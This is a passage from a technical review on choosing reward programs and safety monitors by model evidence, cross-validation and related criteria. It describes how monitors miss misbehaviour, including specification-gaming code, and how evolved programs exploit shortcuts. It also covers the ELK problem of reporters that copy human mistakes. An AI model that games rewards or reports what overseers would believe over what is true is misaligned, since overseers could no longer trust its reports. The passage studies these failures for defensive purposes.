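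An experiment by Soltani and colleagues shows how hard it is to choose among many candidates that fit the data by chance. They took seven known formulas, replaced a random part of each with random code and refitted the constants. They repeated this until they had 100 altered versions of each formula that fitted noise in 100 training points. On average, the true formula ranked 62nd by training error, ninth by AIC, sixth by BIC and fifth by description length. No criterion ranked it first on any of the seven problems, even though AIC, BIC and description length all used the true noise level.

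In the other experiment, Bomarito and Leser compared three ways to choose one formula from the 2,000 that their SMC search produced. Choosing the formula with the highest evidence score gave worse results than choosing with a validation set a fifth the size of the training data. Choosing the most common formula in the final population worked best and needed no extra data. The highest-scoring formula may have done worst because noise or an error in the Laplace approximation inflated its score. Frequency may also act as a hidden prior over formula structures, because mutation and crossover produce some formulas more easily than others and the method does not correct for this.

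### Evolved detectors of false statements

*Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* is the closest test on monitors. Language models evolved Python programs that use the internal signals of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to flag factual claims that are probably false. Most runs lasted 500 rounds, with two new programs per round. The search scored programs on one data set, PopQA, by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random false claim as more likely to be false than a random true one. The best programs significantly outperformed the strongest hand-made method on six of nine data sets.

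Complex programs did not clearly generalise worse. The prompt set the language models a limit of three features. GPT-oss-120B stayed within it, but the Claude models used 10 to 30, and their programs generalised better. For two of the six language models tested, runs with longer programs tended to do better on new PopQA claims. The other four showed no consistent relationship.

The best detector was essentially a weighted sum of 36 features. Its ROC-AUC was 0.84 on the training claims and 0.83 on new claims from the same data set. Logistic regression on the same features, which fits all the weights directly to the labels, scored 0.86 and 0.84. Fitting 36 weights therefore caused little overfitting, which suggests that PopQA has enough labels to determine them. This may not hold for a monitor trained on 200 expert labels, where 36 useless weights would raise the log-likelihood by about 18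 nats by fitting noise.

The right penalty also depends on how the weights were chosen. If a language model writes 36 constants without access to the labels, they cannot fit the labels' noise, and BIC's penalty for 36 fitted parameters would be far too high. Choosing the best of 1,000 such programs fits some noise, which a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, would cover. In this experiment the language model was given the scores of earlier programs, so the penalty should be above 6.9 nats. For monitors, this supports penalizing fitted parameters and the breadth of the search, with little or no extra penalty for long code.

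The experiment did not test the evidence, because it used ROC-AUC, which is not a likelihood. All the searches for this task used a single training data set, and accuracy varied widely on other data sets. The same 36-feature detector scored 0.99 on claims about cities but only 0.53, close to guessing, on X-Fact, a collection of fact-checked claims.

### Programs that predict human choices

Two systems have evolved programs to predict people's choices, as a reward program fitted to comparisons must also do. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, in which a language model writes programs that model how people plan, learn and remember. DisCo fits each program's parameters to the first half of a person's choices and uses BIC on the second half as fitness. To preserve diversity, it keeps several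 separate populations, called islands, and only occasionally moves good programs between them.

After 200 candidates per run, DisCo's programs had better BIC scores than standard hand-made models on people whose data the search had not used. On the planning task, the lead was about 17 nats per person. BIC can therefore guide such a search without the collapse that Kronberger and colleagues saw, though the BIC score had no structure term that could cause one. How much BIC contributed is unknown. Scoring the fit on the second half of the data already removes most of the benefit of fitting noise in the first half, so adding BIC's penalty penalizes complexity twice.

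Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to model 129,087 choices by 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors. They could not use BIC to penalise complexity because every program received the same number of parameters, whether it used them or not. Instead, they combined cross-validated likelihood with Halstead effort, a measure of how hard code is to understand. The exact evidence would distinguish between these programs, because a parameter that a program ignores adds no Occam penalty.

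Many of the programs predicted about equally well but differed greatly in complexity, so Wang and colleagues studied the simplest one whose typical probability per choice was within 0.005 of the best. Over all the choices, a gap that large would add up to more than 600 nats, so a more complicated program could have much higher evidence. Their rule is reasonable for producing a readable explanation, but it allows a much larger loss of fit than a complexity penalty derived from the evidence would.

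No complexity penalty can replace DisCo's Validator, which rejects programs that read the choice they are supposed to predict or use information from later trials. To detect the use of later trials, it corrupts future data and checks that the prediction stays the same. A reward program could exploit a similar leak if the data file always listed the preferred answer first. A short program that rewarded the first position would predict all 200 choices and score almost 138.6 nats higher than a program that guessed. A developer can catch this by swapping the answers and checking that the same answer still gets the higher reward.

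Search makes such shortcuts more likely to win. In one task that Oved and colleagues studied, the top program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same trick. The evidence can't identify this kind of winner as a fluke, because its high score is repeatable.

No published study appears to have tested model evidence on evolved reward models, either as a fitness measure or to select the final model. Systems such as Eureka and EvoNav choose reward programs by other means. When Li and colleagues compared several of these systems, each search tried 72 or 128 reward programs. A structure prior that gives those programs equal probability would penalize each one by 4.3 or 4.9 nats, respectively, before any adjustment for feedback between rounds.

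A team could compare the criteria directly without training any policies. It could evolve reward programs on a few hundred comparisons, use each criterion to select programs from the same final front, and measure how well the selected programs predict several thousand judgements by new raters. Repeating the search on different samples of comparisons would show whether the advantage of structure-penalised criteria in symbolic regression extends to yes-or-no choices, which carry less information than numerical measurements.

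## Evidence and accuracy on new cases

The program with the highest evidence doesn't always predict new judgements best, so a direct comparison on new judgements would be worth running. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence measures how well the prior accounts for the observed data, while a developer choosing a reward model wants to know how well it will predict new judgements after fitting, when the prior may hardly matter.

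Widening Program B's prior from 10 to 100 lowered its log evidence by 2.3 nats, yet both versions predict new choices almost identically. Lotfi and colleagues don't consider this sensitivity to the prior a defect. They think the evidence is well suited to comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit. General relativity has the highest evidence among those explanations because it fits the observed orbit and could have fitted few others. Similarly, the evidence is better suited to testing whether raters respond to length at all than to choosing which fitted program to deploy.

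### Experiments by Lotfi and colleagues

In the clearest experiment, Lotfi and colleagues computed the evidence exactly. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies, with much smaller weights on the higher frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three. The prior gave every weight a typical size of 1, which was far too large for the high frequencies.

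The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. With more than 50 data points, it also predicted the next point better. But its early predictions had been so poor that its evidence stayed below the smaller model's until there were almost 300 points.

The conflict disappeared when the prior matched the sizes used to generate the weights. The nine-frequency model then had about as much evidence as the smaller one and predicted well at every sample size. The evidence had therefore penalised a poorly chosen prior, not flexibility itself. Lotfi and colleagues reply that people compare models precisely because they are unsure which prior is reasonable. People who work with reward models usually have this uncertainty.

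For their best-known result, they estimated the evidence of 25 image classifiers of varying depth and width, using a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, the method used in Laplace-LoRA. They then compared the evidence ranking with the networks' test accuracy. With a prior width of 0.1, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened towards 32, the correlation between evidence and accuracy became increasingly negative, although the prior's width had little effect on the accuracies.

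The correlation between evidence and accuracy on new cases became positive when each layer had its own prior width, chosen by maximising the evidence, but stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks when the whole network shared one width. Lotfi and colleagues point out that developers have no theory for deciding in advance how many widths to tune.

The Laplace approximation may have caused part of this failure, but the problem also appears in the exact calculations on waves, so approximation isn't the only cause. In any case, a developer comparing neural reward models would also have to estimate the evidence.

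Using the evidence to set hyperparameters, which are settings of the prior, can cause underfitting or overfitting. In one test, Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 data sets from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 4. Maximising the evidence gave length scales that were too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points, so the fitted functions were too smooth. In another test, they assumed twice the true amount of noise, and the evidence for one kernel setting peaked near the value that predicted new data worst. With the correct noise level, the evidence was an adequate guide to that setting.

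In an experiment designed to produce overfitting, a Gaussian process had a small neural network as its prior mean, trained by maximising the evidence on 50 points. The model fitted those points but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them. The Occam factor doesn't depend on the prior mean, so it did not directly penalise the network's flexibility. A search over reward programs can create the same problem by writing fitted weights into the code as constants. The program then has no parameters to average over, so its evidence equals its likelihood.

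### The conditional evidence

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional evidence, which leaves out the first m terms of the sequential product:

ln p(yₘ₊₁, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ, M) = ln p(yₘ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₘ, M) + … + ln p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

The conditional marginal likelihood is the ordinary evidence for the judgements after the first m, using the posterior from those first m judgements as the prior. A poorly chosen initial prior matters less because the first m judgements have already corrected it. As with prequential coding, a developer should average the result over several orders of the data. In the wave experiment, the nine-frequency model scored highest when scoring began after 85 points.

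The effect on the invented programs is easy to approximate. Averaged over orders, C's lead over B on the scored comparisons is roughly

2.6 × (1 − m/n) − 2 ln(n/m)

The 2.6 is C's 4.6-nat advantage in fit minus the 2 nats expected from noise. The formula's second term is the penalty for C's four extra weights, which now covers only how much the posterior narrows between m and n comparisons. The table scales each lead to 200 scored comparisons. Its first row uses BIC because the formula fails when m is very small.

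| Comparisons used before scoring starts | B's lead over A (nats) | C's lead over B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | −6.0 |
| 20 | 3.7 | −2.5 |
| 100 | 4.3 | −0.2 |
| 180 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 199 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

The last row shows leave-one-out cross-validation, which gives the same leads as AIC. B beats A throughout, but C overtakes B when scoring starts after about 115 comparisons. Fong and Holmes suggest using 10% or 50% of the data before scoring, and either choice would favour B. Lotfi and colleagues used 80% for neural networks, which would favour C.

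*An index of effective number of variables for uncertainty and reliability analysis* (2026) observes that every common approach leaves one choice to the user. Cross-validation requires a split, information criteria require a penalty per parameter, and the evidence requires a prior. The conditional evidence makes the prior less important but adds the choice of m.

The choice between B and C hardly affects accuracy. If C's expected advantage on new data is 0.6 nats per 200 comparisons, a test would need roughly 20,000 new comparisons for that advantage to reach two standard errors. A developer could reasonably choose B because it is easier to inspect.

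### How cross-validation adds up to the evidence

The evidence combines results from held-out sets of every size, as the four-comparison example shows. Suppose again that the rater picks the longer answer three times. The one-parameter candidate's log probability per held-out choice, averaged over every way of choosing the held-out comparisons, is −0.79 when one is held out, −0.77 for two, −0.75 for three and −0.69 for all four. These add up to −3.00, the log of the candidate's evidence of 1/20.

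The score for holding out all four uses no training data, so it tests only the prior. Fong and Holmes suggest reporting the scores from the early predictions separately, as a check on the prior.

Larger held-out sets penalise flexible candidates more, because they tend to overfit the small training sets that remain. Fong and Holmes cite a 1993 result by Shao that leave-one-out cross-validation can't be relied on to find the right linear model, even with unlimited data. For cross-validation to find it reliably, the held-out share has to approach 100% as the amount of data grows. A developer who wants to know which features raters respond to therefore has reason to include the early predictions.

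The conditional evidence improved some predictions. Lotfi and colleagues used it to tune many hyperparameters at once in a model that estimates the angle of a person's head from a photograph. With one kernel, the mean squared error on people not in the training data was 0.066 for the conditional evidence and 0.12 for the ordinary evidence. With a second kernel, the errors were 0.076 and 0.10. The reported uncertainties for the conditional results, 0.08 and 0.05, are larger than these differences. In separate regression tests with 100 to 700 training points, the conditional evidence did better on small training sets, but its advantage shrank as the sets grew.

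For the 25 image classifiers, the conditional evidence correlated positively with accuracy at both large and small prior widths. To compute it, the team trained each network on 80% of the training data, used 5% to adjust the width of the posterior, and scored predictions on the other 15%. The conditional evidence therefore lacks one of the main advantages of the ordinary evidence, which is that it needs no held-out data. An ordinary validation loss, averaged over the posterior, did about as well.

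Lotfi and colleagues reply that they weren't trying to invent something very different from cross-validation. They add that the conditional evidence can be more practical for tuning many hyperparameters by gradient descent.

### Criticism of the conditional evidence

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues that the conditional evidence can fail for the same reason as the evidence. A model may predict badly because its prior conflicts with the data or because it is misspecified, and only the first problem fades with more data. If the model with the better prior is also more misspecified, it predicts better than the other model at first but worse later. The conditional evidence averages over part of this learning period, so it can still favor the model that will predict worse. Kirsch demonstrates this on a simple binary task. Enough data removes the problem, but Kirsch warns that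 even a large data set may not be enough.

The conditional evidence also scores new judgements jointly, while a deployed reward model scores each answer without learning from the last. In an example from Lotfi and colleagues, two parameter settings are equally probable after training. One gives the next two judgements probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Averaged over the two settings, each judgement has a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. The joint probability is only 0.09, because seeing the first judgement shifts belief towards the setting that predicts the second one badly. The 0.25 figure is more relevant for a reward model that will stay fixed.

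The largest convolutional networks were exceptions to the positive correlation, because they were accurate but overconfident. Dividing their outputs by a fitted temperature improved the correlation. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization"* also questions how useful the conditional evidence is in deep learning.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) recommends comparing Gaussian process kernels by their evidence and then using cross-validation as the final check. A team evolving reward programs could similarly use the evidence to reduce 80 programs to a few, then collect new judgements to test those.

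### PAC-Bayes bounds

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the evidence against the criticism by Lotfi and colleagues and calls the debate "far from concluded". Its main argument is that high evidence guarantees good performance on new data through PAC-Bayes theorems. These theorems put an upper limit on the error of a model whose parameters come from a distribution q. An early version by McAllester (1999) holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

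error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(KL(q ‖ prior) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

Both errors are averages over q. The developer may choose q after seeing the data but must fix the prior beforehand. The KL divergence acts as a complexity penalty here, as it does in the variational lower bound on the evidence.

Such guarantees are weak for small data sets. With 200 comparisons, a divergence of 5 nats and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.196. If a program misranks 35% of the training pairs, the theorem limits its error rate on new pairs only to about 55%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. With 10,000 comparisons and the same divergence, the limit would be 38%.

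Germain and colleagues (2016) derived a bound that depends directly on the evidence. The bound requires the log-loss to have a maximum, which it lacks in the plain Bradley-Terry model. A flip rate of 0.1 sets a maximum because no choice then has a probability below 10%. If program B's log evidence stayed near −111.8 with this flip rate, the bound on its loss would be 1.03 nats per new comparison, compared with 0.69 for guessing. B's log evidence would have to rise to about −72 before the bound was better than guessing.

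Lotfi and colleagues accept the connection but not the conclusion. The guarantee applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. Comparing k models adds ln k to the divergence, the same penalty as a uniform structure prior. For 80 programs, this raises the square root in the example from 0.196 to 0.222. Tuning a continuous hyperparameter compares infinitely many models, so the guarantee no longer holds.

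A model with low evidence may still predict well, because low evidence only weakens the guarantee on its accuracy. Larger neural networks, for example, often have weaker guarantees but better accuracy than smaller ones. High evidence for a program fixed in advance is therefore some reason to trust it, but low evidence is a much weaker reason to expect bad predictions.

### Structural risk minimisation

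Structural risk minimisation adds a complexity penalty to the training error without using a likelihood. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) applies it to learning a reward from an expert's demonstrations. If the expert's policy is optimal for a reward, small changes to the policy can't increase that reward, so the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. The training error therefore measures how far the estimated gradient is from zero. A reward of zero everywhere would have zero training error, so Qu and colleagues require the reward's weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

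The penalty comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. For a weighted sum of features, it is at most

(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_q) / √M

where Φ is the largest size of each feature in the data and M is the number of demonstrations. The method fits the best reward in each class, adds the penalty to its training error, and picks the lowest total.

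Four times as much data only halves the penalty in structural risk minimisation, whereas BIC's penalty per judgement for one weight falls by a factor of about three when the data grow from 200 to 800 judgements. Structural risk minimisation is slower to accept new features because its guarantee covers the worst function in each class, while the evidence averages over functions. The structural risk penalty also depends on the units of each feature, so a developer has to put the features on comparable scales first.

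The method could help with reward programs that have no likelihood, but it requires demonstrations from a near-optimal expert and a suitable form for the expert's policy. Qu and colleagues tested it on a simulated control problem, so its performance on human data is unknown.

### Log score and missed cases

The monitor with the best log score on new cases may not be the best one to deploy. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts are bad. Monitor P gives a probability of 0.3 to all 10 and to 20 good transcripts, and 0.001 to the rest. Monitor Q gives 0.99 to eight of the bad transcripts and 0.001 to everything else. Q has the better total log score (about −14.9 against −20.1, using natural logs), but it gives two bad transcripts the same probability as the good ones, while reviewing the 30 transcripts that P scores at 0.3 would catch all 10.

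| Monitor | Log-likelihood | Bad transcripts caught | Good transcripts flagged | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −20.1 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 0.99 |
| Q | −14.9 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 0.90 |

The table assumes that a monitor flags any transcript with a probability above 0.1. If the two monitors have equal complexity penalties, the evidence favours Q by 5.3 nats, a factor of about 190. But Q misses two bad transcripts, and lowering its threshold enough to catch them would make it flag all 1,000. P is the better choice if missing a bad transcript is worse than raising ten false alarms.

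Better calibration would not change the ranking. If both monitors used the true frequencies in each of their groups, Q would still lead by 4.7 nats, because its certainty about eight bad transcripts would raise its score more than missing two would lower it.

A developer could multiply the log-loss on bad transcripts by a weight, and P would score better with any weight above 3.8. But a weighted likelihood is no longer the probability of the labels, so the Bayes factor would lose its usual meaning. Collecting more bad transcripts avoids this problem. With equal numbers of good and bad transcripts and the same error rates, P would lead by about 0.4 nats per good-bad pair after both monitors adjusted their probabilities to the new mix. So the evidence can favour different monitors depending on how the developer collected the labels.

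Another approach is to set a maximum miss rate and use the evidence only to choose among monitors that meet it. Ten bad transcripts are too few to check the miss rate, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 26% would still catch all ten about one time in 20.

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a good response to the same task. They measured each monitor's miss rate, the share of bad responses it passes, and its false-alarm rate, the share of good responses it flags. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). The table compares prompts that ask only for a verdict with prompts that also ask the monitor to quote the passages that show misbehaviour.

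| Monitor | Verdict only: misses | Verdict only: false alarms | With quotes: misses | With quotes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for quotes reduced misses in all four models but increased false alarms in three. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, it cut the miss rate by about half but made the monitor less accurate overall on the balanced test set. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 transcripts were bad, a monitor asked for quotes would catch 0.8 more bad transcripts on average and flag about 218 more good ones. That would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 270 times as bad as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues mostly tested inexpensive models, so stronger monitors may offer better trade-offs.

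The benchmark also shows that a monitor can do well on new cases of a familiar kind and fail on others. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of insecure code and similar violations. On new examples of the same kind, the model's miss rate fell from 15% to 0.3% and its false-alarm rate from 40% to 3%. But on code that exploited loopholes in a task's specification, its miss rate rose from 43% to 90%.

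Neither the evidence computed from the insecure-code labels nor cross-validation on them could have revealed this failure, because both test predictions only on the kinds of cases in the data. To detect it before deployment, a developer would need labelled examples of specification gaming.

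## What raters approve and what they want

If raters really do favour long answers, AIC, BIC and the evidence will all rank program B above program A once there are enough comparisons, and B will predict raters' choices better. But developers train policies on a reward model because they take its scores to express what people want, and raters may pick longer answers without wanting length. The evidence can't be used to tell whether raters want length, because they would make the same choices either way.

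### Length, agreement and quality

Raters tend to choose longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies that found this with several methods of collecting preferences, while *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) measured a consistent but modest effect. Neither result shows that the raters were wrong, because longer answers are often better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared outputs of known quality, the better output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. The team brought back 12 annotators for 300 judgements in which the weaker output was now longer. This still did not isolate a length bias, since the longer versions might contain more useful analysis.

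Other cases are more clearly mistakes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites a finding by Hosking and colleagues (2024) that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. In medical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were longer and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. A team that fitted program B to those comparisons could obtain strong evidence for a length weight and end up with a reward model that favours less safe advice.

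AI judges can depart from a goal even when it is written down. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a weighted rubric to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed while following Claude's constitution. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

Some biases in reward models do not come from raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as length, jargon and vagueness had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of a trained preference model and −0.12 with those of people. Model evidence can help here, because a program that rewards jargon when people don't will predict their choices badly. It does not help with a bias that the raters share, which is a form of misspecification discussed earlier.

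### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The person's behaviour π is the planner applied to the reward:

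p(R) = π

An observer sees the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward R. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. Everitt and colleagues (2017) proved that whatever an AI system does in this state of ignorance, its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable outcome) under some reward is at least half the worst possible regret.

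A preference for simple explanations usually resolves such ties, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces π and takes only one more short instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three pairs below can be built from π with a few short instructions, so they are close to this minimum.

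| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | They want nothing and choose from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for others | They want exactly what they choose |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for others | They always choose what they want least |

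The same construction works on a sensible pair of planner and reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and adding an instruction to the planner that reverses it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from the opposite.

The remaining step is to show that a sensible pair is more complex than the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A sensible pair has to state the size of every human bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which behaviour is irrational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions. A pair that matches such judgements seems to need information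 that π doesn't contain.

A Bradley-Terry reward model is a noisy version of the table's second row, since it treats everything that predicts a choice as something the rater values. Program B's length weight of 0.66 per hundred words could mean that raters value length, that they value only correctness but overestimate longer answers by 0.66, or that they dislike length by 0.66 but overestimate longer answers by 1.32. All three explanations give the same probability to every past and future choice.

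Under Bayesian updating, comparisons do little to separate what raters value from their biases. Suppose the length weight is the sum of a value and a bias, each with a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that raters value length is 50% before any data, 67% after 200 comparisons, and 68% after an unlimited number. The standard deviation of the value starts at 1 and never falls below 0.71. If the prior on the bias had a standard deviation of 0.1, about 99% of the effect would count as value, and swapping the two priors would reduce that share to 1%. The split between value and bias therefore depends mainly on what the developer assumed about raters' biases.

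### Testing the premises

Program length depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations used to build their pairs be short to write, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A structure prior learned from human examples could favour sensible pairs, but the missing judgement would then come from whoever chose the examples.

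In any ordinary language, reversing program B's reward takes only an extra minus sign in the rule for choosing answers, because a prior centred on zero gives weights of −0.66 and 0.66 the same density. The minus sign adds about 2.7 nats to B's symbol penalty, which gives odds of 15 to 1 against the inverted version. These odds stay the same however many comparisons the raters make, but they become even if the language has a built-in operator for "picks the lower-scoring answer".

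The theorem also assumes that the observer already knows how the person would behave in every situation, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help. But it restricts the observer to behaviour. A rater's statement "I don't care about length" is behaviour too, and interpreting it requires assuming that the rater is sincere and has some insight into their own choices.

The weakest premise is the conjecture that sensible pairs are complex. If people act as they do because they have desires and plan imperfectly, the shortest program for π might contain those desires and that planning, including a long description of human biases. The three pairs in the table would then have to contain them too, and would be longer than the sensible pair. None of the arguments for the conjecture rules this out. But the difference would be only a few symbols, so the opposite of the sensible pair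 would still be almost as short.

Penalising running time does not help much either, because the planner that produces π without using a reward runs as fast as any program for π. Limiting only the reward's complexity fails because the first row of the table has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the other two rows have very simple planners.

### Normative assumptions

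Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and behaviour can't supply them. They think people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants. The rule that a flip rate must be below one half is a small example of a normative assumption, because it excludes raters who usually choose the answer they consider worse.

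An observer can learn more about an agent's preferences by making stronger assumptions about how the agent chooses actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent whose average regret shrinks to zero as it learns. Its behaviour generally reveals only its favourite action in each situation. If the agent instead chooses actions with probabilities that depend on their value, as in Bradley-Terry, an observer can bound the error in an estimate of the whole reward function. According to the paper, this stronger assumption does not capture humans' bounded rationality.

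A developer can impose a normative assumption by restricting the signs of the weights. *From Constitutions to Control* did this in a second version of its reward model, where undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights. When raters do reward such a behaviour, the restriction makes the model fit their choices worse, so the evidence counts against the restriction. In the running example, forcing the length weight to zero turns B into A and reduces the fit by 5.5 nats.

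The developer can avoid this conflict by moving the length term into the model of the rater, as a bias. They fit B as before and remove the length term only when using the program to train a policy. The predictions of raters' choices don't change, so the evidence doesn't change either. This is also better than fitting A directly, because if correct answers tend to be longer, A's correctness weight includes part of the length effect.

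But the assumption that length is never wanted is too strong. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Bu and colleagues (2025) found that two methods of removing length from reward models lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. A useful assumption would have to specify when length is wanted.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts how rational it assumes the rater to be in each comparison where a language model detects signs of known psychological biases. This improved the learned rewards even when the detection was imperfect. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but argues that the method intervenes only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational.

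### Human simulator and direct translator

Monitors have a parallel problem, because what a labeller believes can differ from what is true. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a plan. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A probe on a language model's activations is a simple reporter.

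People train the reporter on scenes they can understand. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree whenever people judge correctly. If a thief replaces the camera's view with a convincing fake picture, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

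Labelling mistakes increase the simulator's evidence relative to the translator's. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and a camera trick fools them in 10. A translator that is otherwise certain and correct has a log-likelihood of about −56 nats, even with the best-fitting flip rate of 1%. A simulator that reproduces every label, including the mistakes, has a log-likelihood close to zero. The two would therefore have equal evidence if the simulator's complexity penalty were about 56 nats larger.

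If the labels contain no mistakes, the choice between the simulator and the translator depends on the complexity penalty. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, which seems like a lot of information, but Christiano and colleagues point out that this model has a fixed size, while the translator's dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones can keep growing with the predictor. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, a rule that finds the people in it may be very long. For a large enough predictor, the evidence could favour the simulator even with perfect labels.

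Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If evaluators' mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions gives the answers the evaluators would approve. A prior cannot select the translator from among these agents, because performing optimally requires copying the mistakes. If evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any of the equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. A structure prior does favor some agents over others, so this second theorem leaves open that some prior would select the translator.

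### Penalties on computation and inconsistency

The Occam factor ignores computing time, so a developer who wants to favour fast reporters has to add a separate penalty. That penalty might favour the translator, because it can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to reason from the video to a human conclusion. Christiano and colleagues consider such a penalty one of the more hopeful ideas. It fails if the training scenes are easy to interpret, because the simulator's reasoning then takes a fixed amount of computing time, while a translator might have to look through a predictor with 10 trillion variables to answer one question.

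"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. This penalty can fail if a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, and a bad reporter can give that answer before the thief has decided.

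Consistency checks compare answers across many scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, it is probably a simulator. Christiano and colleagues expect that a bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, and that this might take less computation than translating from a very large predictor. They consider this counterexample far from conclusive, and some check may still give the translator a large advantage.

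The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes from a later contest. Most proposals explored approaches the organisers had already considered. One approach was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a simulator can also vary its answers, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Another was to require that small changes in the internal state cause only small changes in the answers. But if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" is a small change that should reverse an answer.

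The proposal closest to description length was to compress the predictor's state as far as possible while keeping enough information to answer a set of questions. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample in which the best compression uses the human simulator. It works out which worlds a person would consider likely and encodes only the differences between them, which discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a person. The shortest code could then copy human errors. It is unclear whether any system could compute such a code with a practical amount of computation, and the Center expects a mixture of simulation and translation in practice.

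### What a single trace can show

These proposals assume that the monitor has access to the information it needs. Many monitors see only a trace, the record of one run of an AI system, and Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit on how accurate they can be. Let P₀ be the distribution of traces when the system behaves well and P₁ the distribution when it misbehaves. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good traces the monitor approves and the share of bad ones it blocks. For every monitor,

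balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of traces under P₀ and P₁. If A is the set of traces the monitor approves, the monitor's balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. The difference in brackets can't exceed TV by definition, so balanced accuracy can't exceed ½ + ½TV. This bound holds for any function of the trace, so a better selection criterion, a longer search or more labels can't raise it.

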